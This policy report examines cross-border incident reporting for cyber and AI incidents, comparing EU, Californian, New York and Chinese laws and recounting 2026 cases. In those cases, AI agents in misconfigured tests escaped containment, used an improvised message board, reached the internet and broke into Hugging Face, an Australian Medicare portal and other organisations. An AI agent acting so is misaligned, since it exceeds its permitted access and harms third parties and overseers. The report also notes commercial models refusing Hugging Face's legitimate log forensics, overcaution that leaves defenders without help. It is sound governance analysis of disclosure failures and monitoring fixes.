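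A less formal effort worked better for a while. After a ransomware attack shut a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin agreed that their experts would discuss criminal groups operating from Russia. In January 2022 the FSB arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted on information from the United States. The arrests came eight months after the pipeline attack and weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow may have meant them partly as a diplomatic signal. In April a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel. The ad hoc contact led to arrests, but only of criminals the Kremlin could give up at little loss. It was also far too slow to help a victim during an attack.

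The United States and China reached their own agreement in September 2015. They promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, set up a ministerial dialogue and planned a hotline for disputes over such requests. Ministers or their deputies had met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced the arrangement in 2017 with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which held one round and then lapsed.

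The Wall Street Journal reported a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 about intrusions into American infrastructure. American participants interpreted ambiguous remarks by Chinese officials as a tacit admission that China was behind the intrusions and that the intrusions were linked to American support for Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility. If the American interpretation is right, the closed meeting gave Washington information about China's intent that technical indicators could not provide, though the intrusions had already been going on for years.

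### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rule covers both foreign and Chinese makers that supply products in China. A report includes the product, the version, the technical nature of the flaw and the likely damage. Anyone who finds a flaw generally may not publish it before a fix is available or give undisclosed details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

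The rule can help defenders, because a government that hears about a flaw early can press the maker to fix it and protect important networks. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese deadline also applies to flaws that attackers may not have found yet and that have no fix, which are the kind an intelligence service would want.

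The best evidence that it receives them is *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso. It traces how reports pass from the ministry to the national response team and its partners, which include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft argued that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws.

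Access to the reports does not prove that China used them, though, and no public case traces a flaw from a company's mandatory report to a Chinese operation. Microsoft's argument relies mainly on timing, and other attackers were also using more unknown flaws in those years. Chinese intelligence already had another source of flaws before the rule, because it ran one of the country's vulnerability databases. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found that this database was slow to publish the more dangerous flaws, and suspected that officials were first checking whether they could use them. This makes the suspicion about the 2021 rule more credible, but makes it harder to show that the rule changed anything.

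The Log4j case shows how the state interprets the duty. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the foreign volunteers who maintained it. The ministry reportedly heard about the flaw from someone else two weeks later, and suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months. The 48-hour duty probably did not apply, because Log4j was not Alibaba's own product, but other companies could still see from the penalty that the ministry expected to be informed first.

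Even the suspicion of a leak has reduced sharing. In July 2025 hackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, began exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software the day before it issued its first fixes. Microsoft gives selected security firms advance notice of such fixes, and one theory was that one of these firms had leaked it, though the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned of them elsewhere. Microsoft then stopped giving sample attack code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. The same problem would arise with AI incidents. If A's developer told a Chinese company which unknown flaw an escaped agent had used, the developer would have to assume that the Chinese state could learn of the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

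### Addresses without a duty to answer

So far the UN directory has mainly given rivals a list of contacts. Statements in the July debate fit this reading. Israel mentioned taking part in the ping test and hoped to make the directory a responsive tool for crises. Argentina said the directory's success would depend on states trusting it enough to use it when needed, beyond answering periodic tests. Rivals might well keep a successful exchange secret, so the lack of publicized cases is only modest evidence of failure. But a ping only tests whether an official will answer a harmless message, which is easier than answering one that accuses the official's own government.

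Tonga described the kind of sharing the directory is meant to encourage. After an attack on its health system in 2025, partners sent help quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. But Tonga already had friendly relationships with these partners. It supports the directory because small states cannot keep diplomats everywhere, which is a good reason to have one. With the directory, B's officials would at least have a number to call when an incident begins.

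The gap is wider for AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border AI risk notification, case sharing and joint exercises. States could use the UN directory to send such notifications without a new treaty, but it lists only government offices. If B sent a message at night, A's duty officer could acknowledge it at once and still not know whom to contact at the company that built the agent.

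## AI incident reporting laws and common formats

A's duty officer would have an easier job if the developer had already told A's government about its agent. Several governments now require companies to report serious AI incidents, but the European and Californian deadlines are mostly measured in days, and the duty to report usually begins only after someone has suffered harm. The table draws on the legal texts, including the European Commission's *Article 73* and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

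| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Official secrecy, with a route to foreign regulators | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | National market authority, or the AI Office for some providers | As for Article 55 | Formally, but the rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
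| EU Code of Practice | As for Article 55 | 2 to 15 days, by severity | AI Office | As for Article 55 | Yes, for companies that sign |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour warning | Exempt from public records requests | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Closely follows California's | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual public report from 2028; the office can make further rules | No, from 1 January 2027 |
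| China, cyber-incident measures | Serious incident on an operator's own network | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | Sector regulator and police, or provincial internet regulator | State secrecy rules may apply | Yes |
| China, Emergency Response Law | Disasters, accidents, and public health or security emergencies | Promptly | Local government, which reports upwards | Government decides what to publish | Yes |

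### Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate incident reporting rules for models and their uses. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both articles apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, under the scope rules in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

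Article 73 has more detailed rules than Article 55. The reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The two-day limit applies to widespread infringements and to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, which helps preserve evidence. National authorities must pass every serious incident to the Commission immediately.

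The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system, but providers can have up to 15 days to report, which is slow for an early warning. If the location of an incident is unknown, providers should report to the authority where the organisation using the system has its business, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. That authority may not be in the same country as the people affected, such as patients.

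In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. It delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision must now report directly to it, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count Article 73 as in force. That is formally correct, but it is hard to see which providers would have to file a report under it until the high-risk rules apply.

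For now, the main reporting duty is in Article 55, which sets no deadline in days. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must report within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 but Meta refused, and the first signatories included no Chinese developer.

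### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines four critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
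- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only deception can qualify as a critical safety incident before anyone has suffered harm. If the agent shut down the hospital's records but no patient was hurt and the damage stayed below a billion dollars, the developer would probably not have to report it. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. The statute also does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent in a badly configured test because the agent was doing what its instructions allowed.

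The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for failing to report, of up to $1 million. CalMatters (2025) notes that companies may redact what they call trade secrets before legislators see a report. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027.

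New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the Act's 72-hour reporting limit as a marked departure from California's law. The 24-hour limit is less certain because it comes from an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Extracts from the Act published by IRMI list the same four items for a report as California's law. Companies subject to both laws will have to submit their first report 12 days sooner than under California's law alone, but it need not contain more information.

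### China

China's deadlines are far shorter, but they usually apply to the victim of the incident. Under measures in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious incidents on their networks. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector regulator and the police. Most others have four hours to tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. An operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. The measures grade incidents by their effects, and a leak of a million people's personal data is enough to require a report.

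A large Chinese hospital would have to report the break-in the same morning. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into someone else's network might not have to report it, because the developer's own network might be working normally. The rules for AI services do not clearly fill this gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to report unlawful content and misuse, but is not directly linked to catastrophic risks.

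The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, is broader. It requires officials to report emergencies to higher authorities and forbids delaying, falsifying or concealing those reports. An AI failure that stopped hospitals working could qualify as an emergency, whatever the cause. But the law works through local governments, which would learn of the disruption long before they had any information about the AI model involved.

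### Twenty middle powers

Most governments have no leading AI developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction, and outside experts checked the results. When a completed search found no relevant rule, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish it from a search that had not been done.

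A review of 20 jurisdictions found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and confirmed that a provision was absent in 78 other cases. Ten of the jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, though two of these, France and Germany, are subject to EU law. Nineteen of the 27 provisions had no stated consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no AI provider had a binding duty in force to report serious incidents, and no jurisdiction had a binding duty to report near misses.

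Only six provisions set a definite deadline. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines allow six hours, a Brazilian rule for AI used by the courts allows 72, and the other three are European schedules. The remaining provisions use words such as "promptly", leave the period to later rules or omit it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the periods are not comparable, and argue that whether a deadline exists matters most, because a report cannot be late without one. Even the six definite deadlines cover such different events that ranking countries by how quickly they require reports would be misleading.

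Many countries use existing reporting channels from cybersecurity, data protection or financial supervision for AI incidents. These channels already have staff and known contact points, but they keep their original reporting criteria, which may not cover an AI failure that causes no data breach or service outage. South Korea's financial guidelines partly address this problem by providing for reports when firms fear that an incident may occur, but the guidelines are voluntary and cover only one sector.

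The survey probably understates what governments would hear about the hospital case, because it excludes defence, national security, and general cyber laws that do not address general-purpose AI. A country with no AI reporting duty may still require hospitals to report a break-in. But the survey also found that no body in its sample combines reports from different providers, which is a serious gap. If agents from three companies failed in the same way, three correct reports might reach three offices without anyone noticing the pattern. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that stable arrangements for incident reporting are about as rare as those for cross-border notification.

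### The OECD's 29 fields

A common form would make reports from different countries easier to compare. To design the OECD's form, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible items from four existing databases and frameworks. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to fill important gaps. Seven of the 29 items are mandatory.

| Group | Fields | Use in the hospital case |
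|---|---|---|
| Incident details | Title\*; description\*; AI system's link to the incident\*; submitter\*; date; countries; supporting material\*; system name and version; developer or deployer | Identifies the agent and its developer, if the sender fills in the optional fields |
| Harm | Severity\*; type\*; amount of harm; wrongful or unintended use | Helps to tell misuse from malfunction |
| People and planet | Affected groups; effects on human rights; related OECD AI principles | Shows that patients are at risk |
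| Economic context | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment | Shows how widely others use the same system |
| Data and input | Link to training data | Seldom known on the first day |
| AI model | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems | Shows whether agents acted together |
| Task and output | Task; highest level of autonomy | Shows whether a person was steering |
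| Other | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information | Helps defenders, but could teach a rival the attack |

The form's severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so the form can record a near miss that most laws would leave out. The form works less well as an urgent warning because it has no field for whether the agent is still active or where it may go next. The nuclear convention, by contrast, requires a forecast of how a release will develop.

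Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the OECD form, but no government is publicly known to have adopted all 29 fields for its official reports. The European Commission wants its rules to align with the OECD's incident monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). That could make the data easier to compare, but it does not oblige companies to use the OECD form. A report with only the four items California requires would leave most of the form blank.

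The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, wealthy democracies, has a separate reporting process under its voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer a questionnaire about topics such as how they manage risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Another government can learn from the answers whether a company has an incident team, but the process doesn't require companies to report any particular incident.

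China and Russia don't belong to the OECD, the G7 or the Global Partnership on AI, the intergovernmental group that approved the OECD form. No Chinese or Russian company took part in the first round. The OECD's monitor can still record incidents in both countries when the press covers them. In 2019 both governments endorsed the G20's AI principles, which drew on the OECD's, so they share some vocabulary with OECD members.

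### One break-in, three jurisdictions

Suppose the developer in the hospital case is based in California and has signed the EU Code. An agent running on one of its released models escapes a badly configured test and breaks into the systems of two hospital groups, one in an EU country and one in China. A patient in Europe is seriously injured because staff cannot check a record. Technicians restore both systems within two days. Suppose also that the developer and both hospital groups discover the break-in at the same time. This is an optimistic assumption, because OpenAI was slow to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack.

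| Time since discovery | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Hospital and national cyber authority know about the outage and the source addresses | Developer has the agent's logs and knows it was a test; a safety authority may have a brief warning | Hospital and officials know about the outage and have any clues to its source |
| Day 2 | AI Office still need not know, because the disruption was not irreversible | Office of Emergency Services still need not know | Officials have further details from the hospital |
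| Day 15 | AI Office has the developer's first report on the model's role | Office of Emergency Services has a short report | Officials have the hospital's evidence but no report from the developer |

The European hospital sends its early warning on day 1 because the EU's general cybersecurity rules set a 24-hour limit. The developer might report to the AI Office by day 5, because the Code sets a shorter deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but it could argue that the 15-day limit for harm to health applies instead. If the agent had run on an unreleased model, as some agents in the 2026 break-ins did, it would be less clear that the AI Act applied, because the Act covers models that companies place on the EU market.

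Knowing that the incident was a test gone wrong might prevent retaliation. The developer knows this on day 1, and EU and California regulators should know it by day 15, but none of these laws requires anyone to tell the Chinese government.

### Sending a report abroad

Of the laws in this example, only the EU AI Act expressly lets authorities pass a company's confidential report to a foreign government. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement that protects it adequately. The exchange must also be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. No confidentiality agreement with China covering AI incidents is publicly known, and negotiating one after the break-in would take far longer than the hospital could wait.

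SB 53 allows California's attorney general and emergency office to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments as recipients. The federal government could warn China after receiving a report, but California does not have to forward one. The state must also strongly consider trade secrets and national security before sending any report, and both concerns would weigh heavily if the report was likely to reach China.

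Chinese law is more restrictive for companies. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, an organisation in China needs official approval before it gives data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a Californian hospital, its developer would need this approval before sending its logs to American police. The Chinese government could approve the transfer or send its own warning, but its reporting rules do not require it to do either. If relations were tense, officials might treat the logs as a state secret.

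The Californian developer can call both hospitals on day 1 without waiting for any of these governments. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act prevents this, although the developer's lawyers may worry that the call would amount to admitting liability.

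## Disclosure after the AI agent break-ins of 2026

OpenAI was in much the same position as that developer twice in 2026. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it linked its own agents to the July attack there. In the second case, an agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before it emailed the agency responsible. Neither victim was a rival government, which would probably have waited longer to be told.

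### The agreement among competitors

AI companies already had a standing arrangement for telling each other about dangers, the voluntary agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic and the four other members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a way to talk a model out of its safeguards or to corrupt its training data;
- threats, meaning people who try to steal or manipulate models, and the technical traces they leave;
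- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks or the ability to act without human direction.

An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company arguably belongs in the third category. But the Forum's description of the agreement mentions no event that obliges a member to share information and no deadline for sharing it. Members may use the information for incident response, one of nine permitted uses, but only to improve response plans in advance. The arrangement is designed for specialists to swap lessons, and nothing suggests that members meant it for urgent warnings.

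The Frontier Model Forum reviewed the agreement's first year in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. It did not say how many messages members had exchanged or give an example of a danger that a warning had averted. No public record shows that OpenAI used the agreement to warn the other members before its public disclosure on 21 July.

The victims were outside the agreement too, as neither Hugging Face nor Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application the agents took over on the way, is a member. Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers are also outside it. The Forum says it is working to include more frontier companies and exploring how to share with governments. Admitting a Chinese company would be difficult. American export law could obstruct it, as it did Huawei's membership of FIRST, and China's 48-hour rule would make members wary of sharing unfixed flaws.

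Antitrust law complicates even the existing exchange. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court may treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. A company that warns its rivals about a coming model's hacking skills also reveals what it may soon sell. If they all then delayed similar models, an official could ask whether they had agreed to. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchange within antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property, but it describes them only in general terms. A 2015 American statute exempts the sharing of cyber threat data from antitrust law, though Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. The exemption would more clearly cover an attacking server's address than information about a model's knowledge of biology.

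The other worry is liability, because a lab's frank note to competitors about its own failure could become evidence if a victim sues. Warning the victim directly carries the same risk. Antitrust law hardly applies to such warnings, so OpenAI did not need a competition lawyer's approval to tell an Australian agency about a break-in.

### Ten days in July

The dates in the table come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and shorter public statements.

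| Date | Event | Days since previous step | Days since attack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | – | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 3 | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 1 | 6 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 2 | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and contacts Hugging Face again | 1 | 9 |
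| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its role | 1 | 10 |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports access to accounts on four other services | 7 | 17 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and its outside reviewers publish full reports | 29 | 46 |

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and told the police and the public without knowing who was behind it. In its notice, the company described an autonomous agent system, listed the kinds of data the intruder had reached, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also said it did not know which model the agents ran on. This was a good first notice because users could protect themselves without waiting for attribution.

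When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers without sending the developer any information about the attack.

Most of the delay before 20 July occurred because OpenAI did not know about its own role. It contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face's announcement, but only as a possible victim, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

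Accounts of the next few days differ. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that the companies first communicated on 20 July. They might never have heard about a routine customer enquiry on 17 July, so both versions could be true. Security Affairs' *Reuters* relays that OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI says that the alert of 19 July initially showed no connection with Hugging Face. A day's difference hardly matters here, but it could determine whether a company had broken the law under a 24-hour reporting rule.

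Attribution was quick once the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the name. If it had the name by 16 July, asking OpenAI's security team directly might have saved up to four days.

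OpenAI also missed earlier chances. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 26 May, 46 days before the attack, agents wrote a file to a Hugging Face repository. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents overloaded an internal service, but the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Reuters' sources said OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for employees to watch them all.

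By 8 July, however, OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes the overloaded software, about one of the flaws its agents had exploited. Security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades and know whom to contact. But they did not routinely report an agent's strange behaviour, even within their own company.

### After the first admission

OpenAI disclosed its role a day after finding the link and five days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders. Publishing early let OpenAI present its own account first, but it also let other companies start looking for similar behaviour in their own tests.

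Pressure for more detail grew quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions at a round table on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, as AI executives called for more information, the company promised a technical report but gave no date. The demands suggest that these executives had not learned what they wanted to know through private channels, though some may have worked for companies outside the Forum.

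With OpenAI's help, Hugging Face published a detailed account by 29 July, about four weeks before OpenAI published its own. Fortune (2026) found that Hugging Face's account provided evidence for OpenAI's claim that the agents had been trying to pass a test and had no malicious aim. Records from Hugging Face, the victim, mattered because few people would have accepted that claim on OpenAI's word alone.

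On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period ended three days before the first public disclosure, so their analysis did not cover the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. The public record of that week comes mainly from OpenAI and people who spoke to journalists.

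Smaller victims received less attention. OpenAI said on 28 July that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services, plus a few accounts during other tests. It promised to notify the owners of the services. The account holders may have had to wait for those services to tell them.

### Medicare, 83 days

Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November give an unusually full record of the second case. The timeline follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

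| Date | Event | Days since previous step | Days since break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | – | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email | 1 | 84 |
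| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 4 | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the incident | 4 | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 4 | 96 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 13 | 109 |

OpenAI found this break-in while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia had not noticed it, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered it without the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for a disclosure it could perhaps have avoided, although it had promised to notify affected services and its silence would have looked much worse if the news had leaked.

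The 29 days after 12 August are harder to defend. On 26 August OpenAI published its long account of the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, while the Australian government still did not know about the agent on its own server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI could have warned Australia while it kept investigating if it had sent a short first message and a fuller one later, as the nuclear convention requires.

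OpenAI said in the email that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Most of this information would have come from OpenAI's own records of the run. OpenAI may have spent the extra weeks making sure that no patient data was involved, but Kwon did not say so in the answer.

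OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place. It went at 2:42 in the morning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the mailbox once a day and read the message about 35 hours later. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that employees had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They had followed roughly the routine that worked with JFrog. But the Australian government also needed to know that a foreign company's agent had used the server flaw to enter a state system.

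### The days inside the Australian government

Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported on 24 September that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". That fairly describes the 83 days before the email. The government was responsible for the next 13 days, although the vague label and obscure mailbox made its job harder.

Services Australia received the email on a Thursday, began validating the flaw the following Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. It rated the impact as low. That evening it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and took the portal offline. The directorate reached OpenAI's Australian team the next day. On 17 September the directorate helped schedule a call for 22 September with the company's security team in San Francisco.

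Nobody told the AI Safety Institute for nine days. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, explained that the agency had first focused on checking the flaw, fixing it and searching for further intrusion. This was reasonable for a low-impact fault in one portal, but an institute that knew about the July attack might have asked sooner whether the same developer's agents had entered other government systems. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state websites.

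Officials also had their own reasons for secrecy. On 18 September an employee in the responsible minister's office pointed out news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six overseas incidents, and asked whether the company would publish this one too. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, but the office also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. A rule that left publication entirely to the victim could therefore also lead to long delays in disclosure.

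Services Australia was better able to check OpenAI's claims than most victims would be, because it owned the server and could search the logs for activity that the email had left out. By 18 September, its staff had found no sign of access to personal data or credentials. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese report that relies on another website, later listed authentication data among the material retrieved. The report is weak evidence against the company's account and the agency's own search, but if it is correct, the first notice was wrong on an important point.

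The episode was probably a hack, although some observers doubt it. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* raises the possibility that the agent merely read published information. OpenAI's own email makes this unlikely, because reading a public page does not make a server run instructions or create files on it.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach therefore became public at least three months after it happened. Anthropic did not name the organisations, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how soon each was warned.

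The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have prompted it. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. The review found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a similar search.

In practice, public statements did part of what the Forum's agreement was meant to do. OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave its competitors a reason to search their own records, and it reached Chinese developers and companies outside the Forum at the same time. But a public statement cannot safely include the details of an unfixed flaw, and it reaches victims no sooner than everyone else.

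The table sets the Forum's agreement beside OpenAI's two warnings to victims.

| Design choice | Forum agreement | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A member's own judgement, within three categories | OpenAI connected its logs with a published attack | OpenAI found the break-in during a review |
| Deadline | None described | None; OpenAI called the same day | None; OpenAI took at least 29 days |
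| Content | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Credentials and other traces, which the companies compared | What the agent did, and an offer of evidence |
| Recipient | Other members | The victim | A public mailbox for security tips |
| Confidentiality | Restricted to safety and security uses | Private for a day, then public | Private for 13 days, then public |
| What follows | Voluntary improvements | A shared investigation and published reports | A parliamentary hearing, a taskforce and proposals for new laws |

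The Forum's agreement was the only one of these arrangements the companies had negotiated in advance, and it played no known part in either warning. The improvised call to Hugging Face worked well once OpenAI knew what to say, because Hugging Face was already investigating and the people who received the call understood it immediately. Services Australia was not expecting a message, and the improvised email was slow to reach anyone who could act on it.

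### New promises

OpenAI changed its monitoring and incident response after July. Its August report describes automated monitors that should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour, and page them at any hour in the most severe cases. The company says its current monitors would have warned its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It tested this with hindsight, so the monitors may do less well against new kinds of behaviour. A new response protocol assigns responsibility for notifying affected parties, "where appropriate".

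By 18 September OpenAI had committed to publicly reporting incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 business days if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer period had started on 12 August for the Medicare break-in, the break-in would have become public on 28 August, 13 days before the email. But OpenAI decides which incidents are ready, and the deadlines cover public reports, while victims need to be told before the public.

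At the October hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately, even before it fully understood an incident, and then send regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, the alert came during a scandal in the same country, and the company did not have to search months of old records to find the break-in.

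Old incidents will take longer to find. OpenAI is reviewing runs back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. A reporting deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident would not speed up this search, and could give a less careful company a reason not to look.

Anthropic told the inquiry that it would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected such activity by its models. Neither company's promise is legally binding, and neither appears to specify an office in each country that would receive the notification.

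### Who pays for a confession

Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. Kwon said a legal framework would set "clear expectations", because OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary disclosures. OpenAI had little to lose by supporting the idea once the breach was public, but his explanation is believable. Its staff had no deadline for reporting and no agreed address to send reports to, and they made poor decisions about when and where to report.

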